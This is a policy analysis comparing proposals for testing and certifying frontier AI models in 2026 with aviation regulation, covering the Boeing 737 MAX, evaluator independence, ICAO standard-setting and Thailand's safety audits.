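OpenAI's framework of June 2026 would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI safety institute. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

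The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI's capacity limits how effective such a requirement can be. If five developers each released four covered models a year and CAISI could finish twelve evaluations in that time, eight of the twenty models would be released without a completed evaluation. That number could rise if many of the releases came in autumn.

American drug regulation once had a similar deadline. Under a 1938 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new drug before the maker could sell it. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days and ended automatic approval. A deadline does protect developers from a slow agency,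 but instead of approving a model automatically when time runs out, the rules could require the agency to ask for an extension and give its reasons in public.

OpenAI's framework would also put pressure on developers by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and by requiring large developers to have a yearly outside audit. Assessors certified by CAISI would also examine models that developers use internally.

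President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its framework. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement, and the same section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also selects models for review only by their cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only for its biological knowledge would not qualify. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness.

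| Scheme | Who does the testing | What has to happen before release | If the check fails or is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certification | Manufacturer, with FAA checks | FAA approval | The aircraft cannot enter service |
| *Certified Safe* | Developer, with regulator repeating a sample | Approval before training and again before deployment | The developer cannot deploy the model |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer and independent evaluator | Developer publishes its own test results | Agency may seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use |
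| OpenAI's framework | Developer and CAISI | CAISI evaluation | Developer decides, and may release if CAISI is late |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing | No consequence |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a regulator with full power to refuse approval can fail, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to do some of the checking on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. This helps because these engineers usually know the design better than any official could. But from 2009 Boeing selected the engineers as well as paying them. During the MAX programme, an FAA office with about 45 staff supervised about 1,500 of them.

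The FAA was also trying to delegate more. In May 2017, two months after the FAA certified the first MAX, a guide it had written with the industry set out a path to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in manufacturers' compliance work.

Facing competition from the Airbus A320neo, Boeing had the MAX certified as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. The plane therefore did not have to meet every newer rule, and pilots of older 737s could switch to it after a short course on a computer. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it.

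The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing's MCAS software countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

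The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals because they believed pilots would almost never encounter it. Boeing also failed to report a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that at least four of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who replied reported undue pressure.

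On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX repeatedly triggered MCAS until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

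China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019. The EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March. Other authorities normally follow the one that certified the design, so acting before the FAA showed an unusual loss of confidence in it. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, but the EU's regulator, EASA, did its own review and waited until January 2021. China did not approve the changes until December 2021.

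In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of this was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million. Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act for it, and it cannot delegate findings on critical systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who interfere with the authorised engineers face penalties. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have done all the work itself.

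It is too early to say how well the reform works, since new airliners are rare. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that Boeing has struggled to certify the 777X and two further versions of the MAX, and that the FAA wants to save time by issuing fewer special conditions and exemptions. Closer scrutiny may explain part of the delay, but the two MAX versions have also had problems with their engine de-icing systems.

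### Who chooses the evaluator

AI developers currently have more freedom than Boeing had. They design most of their own safety tests and decide which outsiders can examine a model, for how long and with what access. Boeing's authorised engineers had a legal duty to the FAA, but an outside evaluator of an AI model often has only a contract with the developer, who may not hire it again after a harsh report.

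Something like the MCAS change could easily happen with AI. For example, an evaluator might test an agent that can read a company's files but not alter them. Shortly before release, the developer might let the agent edit and delete files as well, without telling the evaluator. The published evaluation would be accurate for the version tested, but it would be of little use for judging the version customers got.

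A developer that can choose its evaluator also gets several chances to pass. Suppose there are five evaluators, and each independently has a 30% chance of judging a borderline model acceptable. A developer assigned one at random would pass 30% of the time, but a developer that could quietly try all five and publish the best result would pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). In practice, a developer would probably learn which evaluator was the most lenient and go only to that one.

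Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests several remedies. A government could license evaluators. It could also rate them on how rigorously they reason and randomly assign the best ones to developers, at least when the stakes are high. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on one client. Evaluators would have to disclose shareholdings and other conflicts of interest, and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer they had reviewed.

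Good evidence for random assignment and pooled funding comes from a very different industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The effect may be smaller for AI, because a judgment about catastrophic risk is harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

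Even a randomly assigned inspector could have missed a change that Boeing did not report, so independence alone would not have been enough to prevent the MAX crashes. Evaluators also need information that only people inside the company may have. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the software that recognised emissions tests. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators see the uncensored risk report and ask questions about the models, and would penalise misleading statements and retaliation against whistleblowers. It would be useful to add a duty to report any change made after the evaluation.

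Governments could also evaluate models themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. *Certified Safe* also questions whether so few developers could support a competitive market of private regulators, and whether they should trust small firms with their most valuable secrets. The main difficulty is recruitment. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, but only about 5% of Americans with AI doctorates worked in government when *Certified Safe* came out, and companies pay far more. OpenAI suggests competitive salaries and temporary government posts for researchers, though those who plan to return to a laboratory would reintroduce some conflict of interest.

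### Years of certification and months of progress

One objection to type certification is that it is far too slow for AI. The certification basis can stay fixed for five years, and an AI basis that old would now predate ChatGPT. Even a two-month review would take up more than a fifth of a model's time on the market if a better one replaced it after nine months. The same review would take up less than 1% of an airliner's 25-year production run.

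Much of the delay in certifying aircraft comes from building and flying them, whereas AI developers can run many tests at once on copies of a model. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator and developer also do their planning during the months of training. Regulators may get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved many more drugs. Eleven months would still be much too long for AI, and *Certified Safe* counts delay among its serious problems. It may be hard to shorten the review enough without weakening it.

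A review that only American developers had to pass would help their Chinese competitors. This is a good argument for an international baseline, but it also means the first country to require certification takes a risk. Regulators could reduce that risk by starting with a short review for the few most capable models and extending it only when testers find something worrying.

### Small developers and large ones

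Certification also tends to favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales and know from experience what the regulator wants. *Certified Safe* notes that companies with many products are likely to get faster approvals, but considers the problem easy to solve. It argues that training a frontier model costs so much that few small companies would need approval, and that the government could subsidise those that did. This argument is less convincing for a small laboratory that develops a dangerous model at low cost. The laboratory might be unable to afford certification, but exempting it would allow the most dangerous low-cost models to be released uncertified.

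Having only a few large developers makes inspection easier but can weaken the regulator. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so refusing it a certificate would affect jobs, exports and airlines, which FAA officials can hardly ignore. An AI regulator would probably face similar pressure if one of three or four national champions failed a test just before a major release. Industry fees could pay for the regulator's staff, as they do for much of the FDA's work, but the regulator would then depend partly on the companies it might have to stop. A parliament could reduce this dependence by setting the fees in law, regardless of how many models the regulator approves.

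### When an approved model changes

Developers often adjust a model after release. Even if they leave it unchanged, its abilities can improve when someone finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools. A certificate could therefore be badly out of date within months of the tests it was based on.

In aviation, a manufacturer can make small changes to an approved design with little review, while larger ones need fresh approval. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar approach for AI. Developers who retrain a released model to fix a safety problem would notify the regulator and repeat some of the tests without withdrawing the model. They would also retest released models from time to time using the latest methods for drawing out their abilities. OpenAI's framework calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

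The MAX shows why those thresholds need care, since it was a new version of an approved design. Small updates can add up to a large change. If a new evaluation is necessary only when a model is at least 5% more capable than the previous release, a developer could make ten improvements of 4% each and produce a model about 48% more capable without triggering one. Anthropic's framework has a gap of this kind, because it requires new published results when a model is "materially more capable" than any the developer has already deployed, or when its safeguards are materially weaker. Developers should compare each new model with the last version that an independent party tested.

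Regulators would also need to know which version of a model a developer is running. The FAA can inspect an aircraft to check that it matches the approved design. An AI regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model's weights, and this fingerprint would change if the developer altered even one weight. But the regulator would still have to verify that the model answering users on the developer's servers had that fingerprint, and that the developer had not weakened the filters and monitors around it.

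## Who writes the international rules and how they are kept current

A regulator that certifies models needs rules to certify them against. In aviation, ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices (SARPs) and typically takes about two years to adopt a new one. No organisation maintains equivalent rules for AI yet, though by late 2026 there were several competing candidates and plans.

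### How ICAO makes a standard

A proposal can come from a state, from ICAO itself or from an international organisation, according to *Making SARPs*, a guide by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA. Some proposals follow from accident investigations. A panel of experts from governments and industry writes a draft. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical committee, reviews the draft, sends it to states and industry for comment, and settles the text. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* adds that the final recommendation includes an impact assessment and a plan for implementing the standard. The Council then votes, and 24 of its 36 states must be in favour.

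Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, an adopted standard takes effect after a few months unless a majority of all member states object. ICAO has 193 members, so blocking a standard would take 97 objections, which according to *ICAO Amendment Process* has never happened. A state that does nothing has accepted the standard, so ICAO doesn't have to wait for each national parliament to approve it.

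The Council usually adopts changes in March, and states apply them from November. A change takes about 32 months from proposal to application, but it can take longer. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council adopted a standard in November 2015 requiring airlines to track aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. The standard applied only from November 2018.

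Industry supplies much of the knowledge but has no vote. Company experts sit on the panels and industry observers attend the Commission. States nominate the Commission's members, but ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* says they act independently and do not represent any state or region. The treaty text on PacLII bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on the Council. This rule doesn't mention aircraft manufacturers, so an AI version would need to name developers and probably their investors and cloud providers.

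ICAO leaves much of the engineering detail to industry standards bodies such as RTCA and SAE. RTCA, an American body, publishes DO-178C. SAE, an association of engineers, publishes guidelines for the safety assessments that support the one-in-a-billion limit. Manufacturers' engineers do much of the drafting at both, but a manufacturer cannot rely on one of these documents to show compliance until an authority such as the FAA accepts it for that purpose.

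### The right to differ

A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38, and ICAO must tell all the other states. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days to notify ICAO.

States can depart from an international standard by being stricter. In November 2006 ICAO raised the age limit for airline captains from 60 to 65, as long as the other pilot was under 60. The United States notified a difference and kept its limit of 60. American pilots still had to retire at that age, but foreign airlines' older captains could fly in because their licences met the international minimum. Congress raised the limit to 65 in December 2007. A similar recognition rule for AI would put the same pressure on any state with stricter safety tests. The minimum would then tend to become the level at which rivals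 compete, so negotiators couldn't set it low and count on careful states to do more.

A state can also fall short of the standard. For aircraft and crews, Articles 39 and 40 limit the resulting harm. An aircraft's certificate must list every way in which the aircraft fails the standard. The aircraft may not fly abroad without permission from each state it enters, so those states know about the shortcomings when they decide whether to admit it.

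Reporting is the weak point. Some states file many differences from ICAO standards, and the United States publishes a long list, organized by annex. Many others report late or not at all, and ICAO's Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, has repeatedly reminded them of their duty to report. An empty record can mean that a state complies fully or that nobody there has checked, and ICAO needs audits to tell which.

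Aviation can tolerate many notified differences from international standards because one state's difference on, say, runway markings has little effect on competition elsewhere. In AI, if the United States or China notified even one difference on testing before release, every rival developer could have a reason to cut its own tests. An AI treaty could oblige every state to require the tests but let states differ in how they carry them out.

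### Standards bodies and safety institutes

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Both the United States and China take part, which is its great advantage. But an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic obtained certification under it in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for handling risk, but it provides very little information about how dangerous a particular model is.

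Standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a more direct legal effect, because a company that follows them can be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The European Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They were still unfinished in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models much faster, in roughly ten months, with comments from about a thousand participants. The code is voluntary, though, and Meta refused to sign it.

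Government AI safety institutes know more than either group about testing frontier models. Their international network, founded in 2024, renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members compare test methods and run joint exercises, but they have no power to adopt rules, and China is not a member.

In October, Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the most experienced of the publicly funded institutes, ruled out seeking to mandate requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) instead offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. Public money makes the institutes more independent than an industry body, but like private evaluators they still depend on developers for access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design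 an AI Regulator* (2026) points out that companies grant this access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

### From the G7 offer to an industry body

The heads of the leading AI companies appealed to governments at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei asked governments not to "splinter" into different rules, and Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

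Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the offer but have governments and civil society help write the standards, and make the standards enforceable. It also recommended that they cover how companies treat competitors and customers, which would slow agreement. It cited as precedents the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and blacklists countries that ignore them, and the Basel Committee, whose rules national bank regulators enforce. Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee in 1974, although Brookings wrongly credits the G7 with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis. It is still a good precedent, because the committee has no legal power of its own and its standards bind banks only once national regulators adopt them.

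In July Hassabis published a detailed version of his proposal. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers and is funded by them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

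*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported in July that the White House was considering an independent regulator with industry input. The plan then stalled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed new rules. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

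Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without the government. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also run tests itself, which could duplicate CAISI's work. Candidates for its posts included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though 李 adds that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

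So far, the companies have mainly taken from FINRA the idea of industry policing itself. The plan has no government supervisor, and its membership rules are undecided. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) found no account of the authority's enforcement powers. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they could later if their models pass a set level of ability.

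Even a voluntary body could do some good. Three of the strongest developers would learn more about each other's testing, and in the worked game with a moderate penalty, that kind of knowledge makes caution worthwhile. The body would have much less effect on a rival that never joined.

Some rivals also suspect the founders' motives. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the founders also stand to gain from tests that small competitors can't afford.

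Funding is a related problem. Hassabis argues that most of it will have to come from industry, because testing needs a lot of computing power and staff whom the laboratories would also like to hire. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. It proposes that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but that none of their money would fund decisions about what counts as "safe" or "tested". This is stricter than aviation, where manufacturers help write the technical methods but the FAA can refuse a weak one. The planned authority has nobody in the FAA's position.

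According to the article, the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan would also probably be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. China would presumably be even more reluctant.

When six AI companies agreed to the White House accord in September, Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord's outside auditors will need a common standard, which the planned authority might supply. Companies can agree on principles quickly, partly because principles are so hard to violate. In December, several developers also signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" after two months of talks, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

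### OpenAI's plan for standards led by the United States

OpenAI published a separate international plan on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the United States would lead, building on the safety institutes of ten other countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and India. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work. Their standards would cover how to measure AI's part in developing its successors, when a human must review automated research, and how to classify incidents.

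OpenAI compares its proposal to aviation, where states share technical standards and keep their national authority. The proposed standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Unlike ICAO's standards, they would bind nobody until a government chose to put them into law, which makes them more like RTCA's documents. They could make developers easier to compare, but they wouldn't be a safety baseline, because a state could take part and require nothing of its own companies.

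The plan's best feature is that it covers AI research inside companies, which tests before release can easily miss. OpenAI has said it will argue for compatible international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, and a standard for measuring automated research would be a necessary first step.

| Candidate | Expertise on frontier models | Speed | Who has a say | Independence from developers | Position in late 2026 |
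|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Moderate | About three years per standard | National standards bodies, including American and Chinese ones | Moderate, as many experts work for companies | Publishing standards, mostly on management |
| CEN and CENELEC | Moderate | Missed a two-year deadline | European standards bodies | Moderate | Writing standards for the AI Act |
| Network of safety institutes | High | Fast for test methods, untried for rules | Member governments, without China | High, except for access | Joint testing, no power to make rules |
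| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Very high | Probably fast | Three American companies at first | Low | Planned for launch by early 2027 |
| OpenAI's plan | High | Unknown | United States and partner governments, with industry | Depends on the industry bodies' role | Company proposal |
| G7 offer as Brookings would amend it | High | Probably slower | G7 governments, companies and civil society | Moderate to high | Recommendation |

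No candidate does well on every criterion, and aviation has never relied on a single organisation for all of this work. The institutes and the industry body could write test methods, as RTCA and SAE do. A council of governments could decide which methods to accept and how strict the limits should be, but no such council exists.

### Fixed duties and changeable numbers

Some of the rules will have to change often, whoever writes them. A common suggestion is to put general duties in the treaty, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft, and to put test lists and thresholds in technical annexes that states can revise without a new treaty.

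Aviation rules can take much longer to change when they are in the treaty than when they are in separate instructions. In 1990 ICAO's Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 33 states to 36. The treaty sets the Council's size, so two-thirds of the member states had to ratify the change, which took until 2002. The Assembly voted for a further increase to 40 in 2016, and ICAO still lists 36. By contrast, the annex on dangerous goods requires states to follow a separate set of detailed instructions, which the Council can change quickly. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned shipments of lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban applied 39 days later.

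Suppose an AI treaty covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP because, when states sign it, a certain dangerous ability takes that much compute to develop. Suppose also, as in the earlier illustration, that the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. After one year the ability takes only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. States start work on lowering the threshold to that figure, but the compute needed keeps falling while they do.

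| Where the threshold is written | Time to change it | How far too high the new figure is when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| In the treaty | 12 years, as for the Council's enlargement | More than 500,000 times |
| In an annex, on ICAO's usual timetable | 32 months | 19 times |
| In a separate list, with three months' notice | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| In a separate list, by urgent decision | 39 days | 1.1 times |

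The first result is unrealistic, since no such trend would last that long, but a threshold in the treaty would clearly be useless. ICAO's usual timetable is also too slow. Only the separate list can be updated fast enough, and even then, if states revise it once a year, the figure is almost four times too high just before the next one applies. They could allow for this by setting each figure about four times lower, though this would also cover more harmless models. The treaty should also describe the models it covers by what they can do, without mentioning FLOP, so that states could later replace the compute threshold with a capability test without amending the treaty.

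Article 41 exempts aircraft types from a new airworthiness standard if the manufacturer submits them for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. This is reasonable for designs that take years to develop, but an AI treaty would have to avoid such an exception because it would exempt several generations of models.

States could use a quick amendment procedure to weaken the rules as well as to tighten them. France and Germany have already pushed for a higher threshold in the EU. A treaty could guard against this by requiring a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten it. Parliaments may also object to accepting future limits they have not seen. ICAO handles such objections by letting states depart from its standards, but if a major AI power used that right to keep an old threshold, its developers would escape the new one. Their models should at least carry a list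 of the standards they do not meet, much as an aircraft's certificate does, so that other states could decide whether to allow them in.

Voting would be harder to settle. On ICAO's Council, 24 states can adopt a standard over the objections of the other twelve. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let 24 states with no frontier developers set limits for their companies. If each insisted on a veto, either could freeze the threshold by refusing every change. Negotiators could prevent this by having the threshold fall by a set amount each year unless states agreed to stop it. Neither country could then freeze the threshold alone, though either could veto an agreement to do so.

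## Auditing states and excluding those that fall short

Even if states agree on rules and keep them current, some will fail to apply them. ICAO audits its members and tells the others when one has serious failings. It cannot fine that state or ground its airlines, but each of the other members decides whether to keep admitting them. Trager and colleagues propose a similar division of work for AI, in which states would withhold trade in AI products and chips rather than landing rights.

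### The condition in Article 33

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's certificates and licences only if these meet the ICAO minimum, so a state has a lawful reason to refuse aircraft from a country that ignores the standards. China's Civil Aviation Law contains almost the same rule, recognising foreign certificates whose requirements are "equal to or above the minimum standards" of ICAO. China therefore already accepts, at least for aircraft, that recognition can depend on an international minimum.

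Article 33 doesn't explain how one state can find out whether another complies. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner, Avianca flight 52, crashed on Long Island, and the American press began to ask who was checking foreign airlines. The FAA started rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992. ICAO has collected results from its own audit programme since 1999.

### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) examines national aviation authorities, not the safety of individual airlines. Auditors work through standard questions in eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which its practice is satisfactory, according to Deneys' *South Africa 8th globally civil aviation safety*.

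ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* gives an average audit score of 68.67%, and its *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 69% for 2025. The typical state therefore falls short on about three audit questions in ten, eighty years after the Chicago Convention. Scores vary widely: Thailand had about 34% in 2015, while Nigeria rose from 70.23% to 91.45% in April 2026, according to African Pilot (2026). Accident investigation is a weak area, averaging 56.05%. Unlike passing an aviation law, which a parliament has to do only once, fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and continuing inspections need money every year, and states struggle with all three.

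The score gives every question the same weight, so a state could do well overall and still have a dangerous gap. ICAO therefore publishes "significant safety concerns" separately, with a red flag beside the state's name. A red flag means that the state may be unable to oversee airlines and aircraft properly. As ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* points out, it does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

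Aviation audits are infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) counts 20 audit activities in 2025. At that rate, each of the 193 members would get a visit about once in ten years, although ICAO also monitors states between visits. The official who runs the programme wants to explore time limits on old results. A ten-year-old audit of an AI regulator would be worthless, and even a one-year-old audit might predate most of the models the regulator supervises. But few states host frontier developers, so an AI organisation could probably audit all of those states every year with fewer than the roughly 110 auditors on ICAO's roster.

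### American ratings and the European list

The FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) puts a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't. When it downgraded Venezuela, the FAA (2019) listed the possible reasons for a Category 2 rating, which include missing laws, too little technical expertise and poor inspection procedures. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, but they cannot add new ones or sell seats under an American partner's flight numbers. In April 2025, the Category 2 countries were Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of small eastern Caribbean states.

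The EU Air Safety List, created in 2006, is harsher because a listed airline usually cannot fly to, from or over the EU. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) lists 154 banned airlines in June, including 126 from 16 states with inadequate oversight. According to Flymag, another 22 were Russian and six were listed individually. Most of the 154 are therefore banned because of their regulator rather than their own record.

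A listed airline can also lose passengers on routes outside Europe. In a survey the European Commission published with the update, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. The effect on actual bookings is probably smaller, since only 12% said they checked the list before flying.

Exclusion can take a long time to work. The EU lifted its ban on Kyrgyzstan's airlines in June 2026, after 20 years. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the Kyrgyz aviation authority had recently suspended the operating certificates of five of the country's twelve airlines in an effort to end the ban.

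### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

Thailand had much more international traffic to lose, and it acted faster. Its transport minister admitted in 2015 that the country had struggled for a decade to comply with ICAO standards. The main problem was how the authorities issued operating certificates to airlines.

| Date | Event | ICAO score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO audit makes 572 findings, including 33 significant safety concerns | 34% |
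| March 2015 | Japan, South Korea and China block new Thai flights | |
| 18 June 2015 | ICAO publishes the red flag | |
| 1 October 2015 | Thailand sets up a separate regulator | |
| 1 December 2015 | FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2 | |
| 1 September 2017 | Thai airlines without new certificates must stop international flights | |
| 6 October 2017 | ICAO removes the red flag | 41% |
| May 2019 | ICAO checks progress again | 65% |
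| 22 April 2025 | FAA restores Category 1 | 62% |
| August–September 2025 | New ICAO audit | 88% |

In 2015, China, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding routes before ICAO publicly red-flagged Thailand. According to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015), ICAO designated Thailand a significant safety concern on 20 March and told governments before the public. Ten days later, *China, Japan, S.Korea halt Thai air route expansion on safety concerns* (Jittapong and Dhanananphorn, 2015) reported that airlines had cancelled about 100 charter flights to Japan and refunded or changed some 30,000 tickets. Existing scheduled flights continued, so the restrictions most affected charter companies and growing budget airlines.

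The American downgrade had less immediate effect than the loss of access to Tokyo and Seoul. Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States that October, as ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2* notes, so the FAA had little to restrict.

KResearch, a Thai bank's research centre, estimated that the red flag and the American downgrade cost 11.3 billion baht, or roughly $340 million, over two years. The average annual loss was about 2% of the income it expected Thai airlines to earn in 2017. Some companies would have lost a much larger share, since a charter company that could not fly to Japan might have lost most of its business.

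Thailand split its old aviation department into a regulator, an airports department and an office for accident investigation and rescue. *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), a timeline by the new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), records help from British, French and Japanese experts. CAAT made every airline with international flights apply for a new certificate. Nine had passed by the 1 September 2017 deadline, and the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins counted twelve that could no longer fly abroad. Foreign pressure had led Thailand to restrict its own airlines, which ICAO could not have done directly.

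ICAO removed the red flag while 463 of the findings were still open, because it had only required Thailand to resolve the most serious ones. The FAA took another seven and a half years to restore Thailand's Category 1 status. Its final reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings, which Thailand had resolved by March 2025, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025).

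The 88% score probably reflects good preparation as well as good regulation. The regulator, CAAT, describes mock interviews, a folder of evidence for each question and a command centre to handle auditors' requests in *Thailand's Experience in Preparing for and Undergoing the ICAO USOAP CMA Audit* (2026). The score can also change without any change in the country. It fell from about 66% to 62% in January 2022 because ICAO revised its questions, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT*. Auditors of an AI regulator would need some tests that it couldn't rehearse. For example, they could give the regulator's evaluators a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the evaluators found it.

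### Whether exclusion makes flying safer

Showing that exclusion changes regulators is much easier than showing that it prevents crashes. Suppose a country's airlines make 300,000 flights a year and have the recent world rate of 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights. They would have a fatal accident about every 18 years, or about every 37 years if reform halved the rate. Nobody could detect that difference within a decade. A convincing study would have to compare many countries and allow for newer aircraft, better airports and rising incomes.

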